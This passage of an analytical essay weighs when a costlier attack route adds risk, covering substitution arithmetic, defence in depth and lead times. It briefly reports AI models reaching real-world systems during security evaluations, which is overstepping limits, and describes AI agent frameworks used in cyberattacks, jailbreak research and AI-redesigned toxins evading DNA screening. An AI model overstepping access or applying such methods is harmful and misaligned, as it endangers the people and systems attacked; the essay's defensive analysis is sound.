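### What incomplete substitution is worth

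Suppose that closing a route stops n attacks, that a share s of them reappear by other routes, and that each displaced attack does h times as much harm as an original one. The closure then prevents

n × (1 − s × h)

attacks' worth of harm. If half the attacks reappear and do the same damage as before, the defender still gets half the benefit. The closure achieves nothing if the displaced attacks are twice as harmful, and makes things worse if they are more harmful than that. With hijackings and hostage-takings, then, it isn't enough to know that one went down and the other went up.

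The objection that attackers "will just do something else" is therefore weak unless the person making it can say how many will switch and how much harm they will do. Closing the cheapest route can help a defender even when other routes stay open.

Attackers' reluctance to switch also affects how much a new route matters. In the earlier example, if half of the attackers who lose route A give up, the marginal risk of B once A is closed falls from £60,000 a year to £30,000. This reluctance supports the critic's case in two ways, because few attackers will adopt B while A is open and some won't adopt it even after A closes. But it also makes closing A more useful, which undermines any critic who says that closing A is pointless because B exists.

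### Attackers who behave differently

All the software evidence for inertia concerns mass attackers. Allodi and colleagues exclude specialised groups that pursue a few valuable targets, because they can study a victim closely and build an attack to fit. They also mention criminals who attack chip-and-PIN payment cards, which requires physical access. These criminals have a small set of exploits but update it quickly.

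Some attackers regularly use harder routes while thousands of easier ones are open. A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available, and finding one usually takes more work than reusing a known flaw. Google counted 90 of them in 2025, up from 78 in 2024, TechInformed reports. Among the cases Google could attribute, companies that sell surveillance tools accounted for more than traditional state espionage groups for the first time. Espionage groups linked to China exploited at least 10, twice as many as the year before, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

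Spies who use zero-days may still care about cost. A well-run target may have patched every known flaw, and an attack that the victim notices may be useless for espionage, so a zero-day may be the cheapest route that works against that target. A surveillance company can also spread the cost of an exploit over many customers.

These people can be almost invisible in counts of attacks. If criminals made 10,000 attacks a year that each did £1,000 of damage, and a state made one that did £50 million, a study that explained every criminal attack would account for 99.99% of the attacks but only a sixth of the harm. If the state is the only attacker who would use a new route, the criminals' habits are very weak evidence of that route's marginal risk.

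For the rarest attacks, there may be no pattern of behavior to measure. Enders and Sandler could estimate substitution because hijackings and hostage-takings were frequent enough to form a quarterly series. An analyst worried about an attempt at mass murder with a pathogen has no such series and has to reason from what the attacker would want, know and be able to do.

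## When can a costlier attack still add risk?

In 2018 a group of machine-learning researchers applied the neighbour's argument to their own field. Earlier work had shown that a change too small for a person to see can make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture, and well over fifty papers on defending against such changes had followed. Researchers call an input designed to cause a mistake an *adversarial example*. A common illustration was a stop sign with tiny alterations that make self-driving cars misread it.

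In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked why an attacker would subtly alter a road sign to fool self-driving cars instead of knocking it over. A subtle alteration takes a lot of effort and expertise, and it may not work on the cars that come past. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind already blows signs over, so carmakers have to build cars that stay safe when a sign is missing. Those cars should also be harder to crash with an altered sign.

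This is a good argument about stop signs, because altering the sign gains the attacker little for the effort it takes. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that a subtle attack may be easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone notices it. But they looked for a real product where an attacker would need an invisible change, and found no convincing case.

An attack route that looks more expensive can still add risk if it costs less per victim, lets different people cause the harm, is harder to notice, allows a worse outcome, or supplies a step that attackers were missing.

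### What attackers do to machine-learning systems

Many attacks in research papers depend on a *gradient*, a calculation of how each small change to an input would shift the program's answer. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues worked with people from industry on their 2023 conference paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, and could not identify anyone who had used gradients in a real attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, most of them from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. Some would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted. Others were carried out by academics who meant no harm, and it was unclear who else would bother.

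More recent papers disagree about how much risk gradient-based attacks add when real attackers may be unable to compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that expensive defences against these attacks bring little benefit for programs that watch network traffic for intruders. Real attackers can't see inside such a program and aren't allowed to query it, so the practical attacks are simple changes made blind. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that attackers may not compute gradients, but suggests that they could get past a malware detector with a cruder version of the same attack, trying random changes and keeping whichever worked best.

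If that is right, a critic can't dismiss a weakness just because nobody would copy the researcher's method. The demonstration may have been needlessly elaborate, and the risk depends on the easiest way to exploit the same weakness. However, the 2025 paper assumed that such an attacker exists and did not observe one. Random search also requires a way to check each guess against the detector. A malware author may have that, but someone trying to evade a company's network monitor usually doesn't.

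The absence of known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. Defenders will undercount attacks that fool their detectors, even if they search hard, because the detectors don't flag them.

### More to set up, less per victim

A comparison of two routes can come out differently for one victim and for a thousand. Suppose a skilled person can break into a company by hand for £2,000 worth of time. An automated system costs £50,000 to set up and then £20 per company. For a single break-in the automated system is about 25 times dearer, and a critic would be right to dismiss it. The break-even point is

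(extra set-up cost) ÷ (saving per victim) = 50,000 ÷ 1,980 ≈ 25.3

so from the 26th company onwards the automated route is cheaper. For 1,000 companies it costs £70,000, while the manual route costs £2 million.

The lower cost per victim also makes more targets worth attacking. A small firm from which an attacker could make £500 was not worth attacking when a break-in cost £2,000, but it is at £20. Attacking 10,000 such firms would make a profit of £4.75 million after the set-up cost.

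Something like this seems to have happened in the autumn of 2026. In a post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out a cyberattack largely by itself. Their makers designed them for *red teaming*, in which a company has its own defences attacked to test them. Criminals avoided the set-up cost because the frameworks had already been built.

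Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks exploited old weaknesses that the systems' owners should have patched sooner. But attackers could now work faster and more persistently at low cost, by combining the frameworks with open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. A typical attack tried all of a target's internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some victims suffered outages, and others lost control of their systems.

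In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC said that the frameworks gave the typical attacker no new capability, but also credited them with "an uplift in capability". These statements are easier to reconcile if we separate what an attacker can do to one target from what they can do to many. The frameworks are faster than a person working without them, search more exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and are cheap to run at scale, so an attacker can try techniques they could already use on many more targets.

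The NCSC described a rise in AI-assisted attacks, but marginal risk depends on the total number of attacks, and some of these may have replaced ones that people would otherwise have made by hand. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that at the beginning of November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws that vendors were finding. A month later, some security companies were turning away would-be clients because they couldn't keep up with the increase in attacks, which was blamed on AI. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) adds that not everyone in the industry agrees. The total has probably gone up, but nobody can yet say by how much.

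The critic is still right about what to fix. The NCSC said that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. An organisation that took "not novel" to mean "no added risk" would misjudge the danger, but patching its old flaws would still be the right decision.

### Different people

An attack that is hard for the usual attackers may be easy for someone else. Putting stickers on a stop sign adds no new attackers, because whoever does it has to stand beside the sign, and anyone who can do that can cover it up. An attack on the same cars over the internet would add potential attackers even if it were much harder, because people on other continents could attempt it.

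AI might let people without hacking skills carry out attacks. Johnson reports on a conference talk by Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, about an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked a model to find a way in, without telling it which services to try or how to scout them. Within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw in how a website passed requests to its database.

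An attack that needs so little instruction is within reach of many more people. But short instructions don't prove that the attacker was unskilled, since an expert in a hurry might type the same thing. The dozens of groups that CrowdStrike tracks now delegate more of their decisions to AI, which is good evidence that AI saves attackers labour but weaker evidence that it brings in newcomers. To show that it brings in newcomers, an investigator would need to find attacks by people who could not have carried them out before.

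A new attacker can also be an AI model. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of these cases involved basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. These routes were old and easy, which fits the critic's view. The risk still rose, because few owners of those systems would have considered a model under test a possible intruder.

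### Harder to notice

A chatbot that gives anyone instructions for building a weapon can add risk even if the same instructions are on the web, though people usually argue that it adds none because anyone could search for them. A search engine may log the query and pass it to the police, and some of the top results may be traps. If nobody monitors what people ask the chatbot, they can get the same instructions with less danger of being caught.

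Suppose 100 people a year search for the instructions intending to use them, and the police stop 30 of them because of their searches. If all 100 switch to an unwatched chatbot, 30 more reach the next stage, even though everything they learn was already public. The increase depends on how well the police monitor searches. If they stop only one of the 100, the switch adds only one person.

A chatbot's marginal risk could also be negative, if attackers who switch to it become easier to catch. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs and report users, and it may monitor them more closely than a search engine company does. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model that runs on the user's own computer, so two models that give identical answers may add different amounts of risk.

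The AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 were easy to notice because software that tries everything at speed leaves many traces. The cheap new route was therefore the more visible one, although Martin reports the NCSC's warning that this may change if the makers of future frameworks "prioritise stealth". Victims can also notice an attack without finding out who did it. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malicious software for each attack, which makes it harder for investigators to recognise a group by its usual tools. Being harder to identify matters a good deal to a criminal who fears prison.

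A quiet attack can also last longer, which is the strongest argument that an altered stop sign adds risk. Suppose a road crew replaces a fallen sign after one day, but nobody notices stickers on a sign for 60 days. If the stickers mislead only one car in 20 and the fallen sign affects every car, the stickers still cause three times as many errors. Most of this advantage disappears if cars can safely handle a missing or misread sign, as Gilmer and colleagues say they must.

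### A worse outcome

The critic's second premise is that a cheaper route leads to the same harm. If the new route leads to greater harm, the critic is comparing the costs of two different outcomes.

The NCSC had found nothing novel in the attacks it had seen by 24 November. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which said that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The post responded to a result from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models on practice networks called ranges. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the institute's hardest range, where nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC also said it expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years.

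A practice network is not a power station, and the two years are a forecast. Still, the added risk to the power grid depends on how easily anyone could already have shut it down, so a critic can't answer a worry about the grid by pointing out how easily criminals break into badly maintained companies.

Someone must also want the worse outcome. Most thieves, for example, would gain nothing from a power cut. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile groups' goals, though it makes them faster and more efficient. So the concern is people, perhaps few, who already wanted to do greater damage but lacked the means.

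### A missing link

Some tools are useful only to an attacker who has everything else the attack needs. In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using a new tool for one step of an otherwise familiar attack. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the steps, based on the company's own report.

In June an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its customers' currency, downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and claimed to represent a company that did not exist. After several interviews they asked him to download a coding test that contained malicious software.

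On 20 October the attackers used this second engineer's computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorises payments. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes and then moved to others. By 3 November Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the money. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

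Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post that the Binance hack was new in that the victim had AI for the attackers to use (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). Every other step was classical, Segal said: "None of it required a model." Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, has put more emphasis on the attackers' own AI. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Zhao told the Oxford Union the industry suffers three or four hacks a day as AI helps attackers. Both may be right, since AI could make thefts more frequent without having been necessary for this one.

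The attackers already controlled a colleague's computer, so the risk added by the internal tool depends on how else they could have reached the two developers from there. If another route would have taken an extra week's work, the tool saved them a week. If there was no other route, the theft depended on the tool. The fake job interview did a different job from the tool, so the fact that interviews take less effort than hijacking an AI tool doesn't show that the tool added little risk. To show that, a critic has to name an easier way to get from the colleague's computer to the two developers.

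Improving only the weakest step of an attack can add a lot of risk. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through all the other steps and a 5% chance of getting through the weakest one. The attack succeeds 1% of the time. A tool that raises the 5% to 50% raises the success rate of the whole attack to 10%, even though the tool could not steal anything by itself.

Defenders can use the same arithmetic, because blocking any one step breaks the chain. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. That would have stopped the fake coding test even if the engineer suspected nothing, and the attackers would have needed another way to reach the AI tool.

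### When does another jailbreak teach anything?

A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a chatbot to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers have published many, so people usually respond to a new one by saying that attackers already had plenty. In an April 2025 post, *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando makes a related complaint about how useful such papers are to other researchers.

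Rando asks whether a paper uncovers a new vulnerability, which would help people understand how safeguards fail, or only presents a better attack on a known one. Rando thinks too many papers take models already known to be vulnerable to a method and show that a variant works 5% more often. Researchers still test models with one of the early jailbreaks and ignore its slightly improved successors. Rando also sees little value in showing that a small change gets around a patch, since patches are known to leave the underlying weakness in place.

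The extra 5 percentage points also make little difference to most attackers. If a jailbreak works on 80% of attempts and a variant works on 85%, an attacker who makes three independent attempts will succeed at least once 99.2% of the time with the original and 99.7% of the time with the variant.

Rando argues that a new jailbreak is worth publishing if it defeats a model or defence that is supposed to be robust, or explores a new kind of system, such as an AI agent. One success is enough to refute a claim of robustness, so another jailbreak of a model that already has twenty known ones refutes nothing new.

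A robust defence has closed the cheap routes, so a jailbreak that beats it may be the cheapest route left. Researchers therefore face an awkward choice, because the papers that teach the most are often the ones that would help attackers most, and Rando would rather nobody wrote many of the papers that are safest to publish.

Rando's question is a good guide to academic value, but it wasn't meant to measure danger. A variant that teaches researchers nothing could still add risk if it needs much less skill than the original or escapes the developer's monitoring.

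Rando added several objections from colleagues to the post. One was that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help decide. Another was that incremental papers bring people into the field and build up knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees with the point about incremental papers, but thinks the same people could often learn more by working on something else. Others said that the field was making progress. Rando accepts that chatbots have become harder to break in practice, and attributes this mostly to companies surrounding their models with other, secret components. Every system had still been broken in some way, and the secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether anyone has solved the underlying problem.

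### A short test

Somebody who hears that "there are easier ways" can ask the critic five questions:

1. What is the easier way, and does it lead to a harm as bad as this one?
2. Who could use the new route but not the easier one?
3. What would each route cost for one victim, and for ten thousand?
4. Who would notice each attack, how soon, and could they tell who was behind it?
5. If the attack takes several steps, what else could do the job of this one?

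If the critic can name an easier way and none of the answers favours the new route, the objection holds as long as the easier way remains open. If an answer does favour the new route, the route may add some risk, but someone still has to estimate how much, based on how many attackers the answer applies to and how much more harm they would do.

Gilmer and colleagues discuss a case where the answer depends on the fourth question. An intruder wants to get past a face-recognition camera by impersonating someone who is allowed in. Researchers had shown that specially made glasses could fool the program. If a guard stands next to the camera, the intruder would do better with a high-quality prosthetic disguise, because the disguise has to fool the guard too. Without a guard, the intruder only has to fool the camera, and the glasses may well be cheaper than the prosthetic.

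## Does defence in depth justify guarding a route that attackers do not yet need?

The trick glasses fail when a guard stands beside the camera, so the building's owner could conclude that fixing the camera can wait. *Defence in depth* is the use of several protective layers, so that an attack must pass all of them. People who favour it would fix the camera now, even though no intruder has a use for the glasses yet, because the glasses would be enough whenever the guard fell asleep.

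### Layers with holes

The best-known picture of defence in depth comes from the study of accidents. The psychologist James Reason compared the barriers in a complex system, such as a hospital, to slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that every slice has holes, which open and close at random. A patient comes to harm when the holes in all the slices happen to line up.

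Suppose a building has three layers of security that each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently. The share of attempts that get through is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. If somebody finds a sure way past one layer, the other two let through 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 in 100.

In general, if q_i is the share of attempts that layer i lets through, a sure way past layer j raises the share that succeed by

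(1 − q_j) × the product of q_i over all the other layers

Here that is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, or 9 extra successes per 1,000 attempts. The hole makes an attacker ten times as likely to succeed whatever state the other layers are in, but the number of extra successes depends on those layers. If the other two have already failed, the hole adds 900 successes per 1,000 attempts. A hole that adds few successes today can therefore suddenly become serious when other layers fail, and owners don't always notice when one does.

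When an attack must get through every layer, an extra percentage point of protection helps most on the strongest layer. In the lock and window example, it helped most on the weaker one because the house was safe only if both held. If one layer lets through 2% of attempts and another lets through 50%, then 1% pass both. Cutting the 2% to 1% halves that, while cutting the 50% to 49% only lowers it to 0.98%. Halving the 50% would help just as much as halving the 2%, though, and it may be far cheaper.

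### Attackers who never meet the layers

An attacker needs only one route but has to pass every layer on it. A hole in a layer therefore matters only for attackers who would otherwise have to get through that layer.

Suppose 100 people a year try to get into the building. Five try the lobby, which has the three layers, and 95 try a side door with a poor lock that half of them can defeat. On average, 47.5 people a year get in through the side door and 0.005 through the lobby. If a researcher finds a sure way past one of the lobby's layers, the lobby's figure rises to 0.05. The researcher can truthfully report that the risk in the lobby has increased tenfold, but the total number of intruders has risen by about 0.1%.

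If the owner bricks up the side door and all 100 people try the lobby instead, the same hole adds 0.9 intruders a year, twenty times as many as before.

Some layers of defence protect several routes at once. Suppose the lobby and the side door both lead to an inner door, which stops 90% of the people who reach it. A method that always gets people past the inner door would add about 43 intruders a year, even with the side door open. A critic can't dismiss this method by saying there's an easier way in, because people who take the easier way still have to get past the inner door.

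### Holes that line up

Reason's Swiss cheese model was meant for accidents, in which holes in the layers of defence line up by chance. A burglar looks for holes deliberately, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that the model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action".

A layer that stops 90% of attempts may give every attempt a 10% chance of passing, or it may always let one method in ten through and block the other nine. In the second case, it stops nobody who has learned which method works. A test that averages over methods gives 90% in both cases.

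Layers can also fail on the same attempts. If the same 10% of attempts pass all three layers, 1 attempt in 10 succeeds, instead of the 1 in 1,000 expected if the layers failed independently, and the second and third layers add no protection. A sure way past only one layer would not help attackers in this case, because the other two would still stop the same attempts. A method that exploits a weakness shared by all three is more dangerous because it passes all of them at once. Even if only 1 attempt in 100 uses such a method, at least 1 in 100 will succeed, however well each layer performs when tested alone.

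### The Paraphrase Project

A real example of a shared hole comes from companies that make DNA to order. A scientist who wants to study a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it. A malicious customer could try to order the DNA for a toxin, so many companies check both the customer and the order. Their screening software mostly looks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones.

In the autumn of 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that screening software would miss it. Wittmann used the tools to generate thousands of versions of the toxin ricin, changing the sequence of building blocks while trying to keep the protein's shape and possibly its function. Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the versions through their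 screening software, which missed them.

The project then grew to 72 proteins, team members said on a Microsoft Research podcast. Of these, 62 were toxins under export controls or of similar concern, and 10 were viral proteins. The team generated between a few hundred and a couple of thousand variants of each and predicted the shapes of about 70,000 in all. They scored each variant on how closely its predicted shape matched the original's and how reliable the prediction was likely to be. Variants that scored well on both were the most likely to work, and some of the screening tools flagged hardly any of them.

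The software's makers then patched it. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), the design tools had left the structurally important parts of the toxins unchanged, which gave the software a better target. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that the patches greatly improved detection. In the earlier preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the patched tools detected an average of 97% of the variants judged more likely to work, so about 3% still passed.

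The 3% that this layer misses is a share of designs, not of attackers who use such tools. The misses are unlikely to be random, since software of this kind does worst on the designs that least resemble the original. Companies also differ in ways the average doesn't show. NIST, the US standards agency, ordered diagnostic material that contained some smallpox sequence, and one company flagged the order and required further checks on the customer. NIST then sent the same order to other companies, which handled it differently.

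Customers can choose between companies, so the screening layer is itself a set of alternative routes. Suppose 39 companies each catch 97% of dangerous designs and a fortieth catches 50%. The average catch rate is almost 96%, but someone who knows which company is weakest can order from it and face a catch rate of only 50%.

In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether four patched tools could recognise redesigned proteins from short pieces of their DNA. Two could do so without further changes. A third missed too many dangerous pieces and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but other versions of both did better. The results are reassuring about pieces of designs that the tools already catch at full length. However, the test included only designs that at least three of the four tools had flagged before,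 so the results don't cover the designs that still got past the patched tools.

### Who got to see the method

The team borrowed a practice from computer security, where people who find an unknown flaw often keep it secret until a patch is ready. They worked confidentially for ten months. In about July 2024 they disclosed the weakness and the patch together to the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body of more than 40 companies and organisations. The paper came out in *Science* in October 2025.

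Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the researchers decided whom to tell during the project. They reasoned that anybody with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be included. Jacob Beal, who worked on one of the screening tools, saw "no point in trying to erect a door behind them". This version of the critic's argument is easy to check because it concerns particular people and what they could already do.

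The team withheld the sensitive details from everyone else, and the journal's reviewers objected. The Tech reports that the first version was too vague for anybody to reproduce. To solve this, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team sorted the data and code into tiers by hazard and left them with a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and purpose. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. The team also gave the nonprofit an endowment to keep this going, and the arrangement allows material to be released once the danger has passed.

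Publishing the details after the patch made them less useful to attackers. Before the patch, they would have given attackers a way past nearly the whole layer at some companies. Afterwards, they were useful mainly against the remaining few per cent and any company still running old software. Other makers of screening tools could also learn from the paper.

### Was the hole worth closing?

A critic can object that nobody made any of these proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) tested harmless proteins in a laboratory and found that variants with the right predicted shape did not necessarily work. The design tools could not reliably rewrite a protein to both stay active and escape screening. Checking which variants worked also took considerable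 time, skill and money.

That finding is becoming dated, because Ikonomova and colleagues tested models that were common in early 2024. Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that in August 2026 Anthropic's Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets. Designing a binder is a different task from disguising a toxin, but it would be unwise to assume that the design tools have not improved. However, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues judged in July 2026 that current tools were largely incapable of producing working proteins different enough from the originals to make the patched software useless.

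Designing the protein is also only one step in producing a toxin. Natalio Krasnogor, a professor at Newcastle University, told the Science Media Centre that getting from a sequence to a useful quantity of working toxin is far from simple, though he thought the risk was serious. There are also simpler ways to obtain a toxin or avoid the screening than redesigning a protein with AI.

This objection is strong for ricin, which occurs in nature, so a poisoner can get it without going through a DNA company. The objection is weaker for a protein that does not exist in nature, because somebody has to make its DNA first. This is why Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues call DNA synthesis a choke point for AI-designed proteins. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a plan from the think tank IFP, makes a broader case for screening orders, since an order reveals both what somebody wants and who they are.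 Many other plans for preventing misuse assume that screening works, and they lose value if it doesn't.

The patch was also cheap compared with most ways of adding a layer. The companies were already running the software, and Wittmann described the first fix on the podcast as making some changes to the tools. Testing more proteins and improving the patches took more work, and the resulting paper has a dozen authors. As an invented example, suppose the whole project cost £5 million and the harm in question would cost £10 billion. The project would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that harm by 1 in 2,000. It would do so if it stopped an attack that had a 1% chance of being tried before the patch became obsolete, and the attackers had a 5% chance of managing everything else if the screening failed. Someone who thinks the combined chance is a hundredth of that should conclude that the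 money was wasted, but they would need to justify their estimate too.

It is less clear how long the patch will last. In HotHardware's *Researchers Warn AI Can Design Zero-Day Biology Threats With Deadly Toxins*, Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, argues that defenders will have to retreat from "this supposed choke point". Adam Clore, a co-author who works at one of the DNA companies, calls the situation "something of an arms race". A cheap patch can still be worth having for a few years, but Cohen's view is a good reason not to rely on this layer alone.

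### The argument, and what it leaves out

Stated in full, the case for repairing a layer that attackers do not yet need to beat is:

1. Any layer can fail, and the defender may not know when.
2. An attacker must pass every layer to do the harm.
3. The layers mostly fail independently.
4. So a hole in one layer makes success several times as likely, and the defender can't count on the other layers to make up for it.
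5. The harm would be terrible.
6. So the defender should close the hole, even if no attacker needs it today.

The side door makes the second premise false for most of the people in the example, and for a poisoner who wants ricin. The third premise is doubtful wherever layers rest on the same assumption. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* notes that similarity-based screening rests on the assumption that dangerous sequences will keep resembling entries in a database. A second similarity-based tool therefore adds less than its own detection rate suggests. Checks on the customer are more independent, because redesigning a protein doesn't make its buyer look more legitimate, but *Beyond sequence similarity* cautions that they can't replace checks on the order.

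Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because they leave out the cost of the repair. The same reasoning would support a fourth layer, a fifth, and so on without end, since each one makes a terrible harm less likely. The defender has to compare each layer's cost with the protection it adds to the other layers.

Suppose attackers make one attempt a year, a successful attempt does £10 million of damage, and each layer of defence costs £50,000 a year and stops 90% of the attempts that reach it.

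| Number of layers | Attempts that succeed, per 1,000 | Yearly harm prevented by the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | £9 million |
| 2 | 10 | £900,000 |
| 3 | 1 | £90,000 |
| 4 | 0.1 | £9,000 |

A terrible harm justifies more layers of defence, but still a limited number. If each layer cuts the remaining risk to a tenth, for example, the fourth might cost more than it saves. If the damage were then a thousand times greater, the fourth, fifth and sixth layers would be worth their cost, but the seventh would not.

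If every attacker faces all three layers, a method that always gets past one of them causes £90,000 of expected harm a year until somebody repairs that layer. The owner should pay no more than that for each year the repair will last. If 95% of attackers use a side door instead, the figure drops to £4,500.

When layers are independent, the defender can rank them by their cost per halving of the risk. A £3 million layer that divides the risk by ten is slightly better value than a £1 million layer that halves it, because dividing by ten is equivalent to about 3.3 halvings, at roughly £900,000 each. To decide when to stop adding layers, the defender still needs an estimate of the total harm.

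Such a ranking would be useful for the larger proposals. Owens describes a report by the research organisation RAND that recommends nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, from restricting access to sensitive data to preparing public health services. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, wants a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches". If each measure independently stopped half of all attempts, 1 in 512 would get through, and dropping any one measure would double the risk. Because that would be equally true of all nine, it would not help a government with money for only three decide which to choose.

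For DNA orders the ranking is easier to guess. Getting the patch to the weakest company probably comes first, because the patch already exists and customers can choose where they order. Better checks on customers come next, because their failures overlap least with the software's. Another tool that looks for resemblance would rank much lower. Software that predicts what a protein does would remove the weakness these tools share, but Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues found in July 2026 that nobody yet had a version ready to use.

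## Should a route be guarded now because the cheaper ones may close later?

The critic's argument that a more expensive route adds no risk holds only while a cheaper one stays open. Defenders spend much of their time trying to close the cheap routes, and sometimes they succeed. A defence against the more expensive route also has a *lead time*, the time it takes to build and deploy. If the cheap route closes in three years and the defence takes five, a defender who starts today will leave the more expensive route unguarded for two years after the cheap one closes.

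The possibility that cheaper routes will close later can be a good reason to guard against an attack that nobody yet needs. But this argument is easy to abuse, because almost any far-fetched attack could eventually become the cheapest. Whether it holds in a given case depends on dates, probabilities and prices.

### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers already reason this way about quantum computers. *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) warns that a large enough one would break the public-key cryptography that internet users now rely on. Nobody has built one that large, and a thief who wants to read a company's email today would do better to steal a password, so by the critic's reasoning the quantum attack adds no risk.

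But an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when the machine arrives. Mosca's rule for this problem compares three lengths of time. Let x be the number of years the secrets must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until the attack works. The owner of the secrets is in trouble if

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 10 years, the hospital needs 7 years to change its systems, and the machine arrives in 12. The first two periods add up to 17 years, so the hospital is 5 years short. Anything it sends between year 2 and year 7 will become readable while it is still sensitive. To avoid that, the hospital would have had to start 5 years ago. A company whose secrets stop mattering within a month can wait much longer. Mosca therefore urged that systems needing long-term confidentiality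 move even sooner than others.

Most attacks don't work on recordings. A burglar can't take next year's lockpick to last year's house. Without x, the rule says only that a defence is late if its lead time is longer than the time until the attack matters. A route that is currently too dear will start to matter when the cheaper routes close, or when its own cost falls below theirs. If L is the lead time and T is the time until one of those things happens, then

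years without protection = L − T (or zero, if T is longer)

By the same rule, a defender can sometimes wait. If the lead time is 5 years and the cheaper route will certainly stay open for 12, the defender doesn't need to start work on guarding the new route for another 7.

### What a head start is worth

In the earlier example, 100 attackers could afford route A, 10 could afford B and 4 could afford C. B added no attackers while A was open, and six once A closed. Suppose that A has a 50% chance of closing in exactly three years and otherwise stays open, and that guarding B takes five years.

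If the defender starts today and A closes, six extra attackers can use B for two years, which makes 12 attacker-years. Since A has only a 50% chance of closing, the expected exposure is 6 attacker-years. At the £10,000 of expected harm per attacker-year in that example, the total is £60,000.

A defender who waits for A to close before starting will be exposed for the full five years, so the expected exposure is 15 attacker-years, or £150,000. The head start is therefore worth £90,000.

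Starting now also costs more on average, because there is a 50% chance that guarding B will prove unnecessary. Suppose the guard costs £180,000. A defender who starts now will certainly pay that, while one who waits has a 50% chance of paying it. Starting now therefore adds £90,000 to the expected cost, which exactly cancels the benefit.

A better plan than either is often to do the slow, cheap work now, such as design, testing and agreeing on a standard, and to build only if A closes. This work may take up much of the lead time. Suppose the first two years of work on B cost £20,000 and the last three cost £160,000. The defender can spend the £20,000 now and the £160,000 only if A closes.

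| Plan | Expected spending | Expected exposure | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start everything now | £180,000 | 6 attacker-years | £60,000 | £240,000 |
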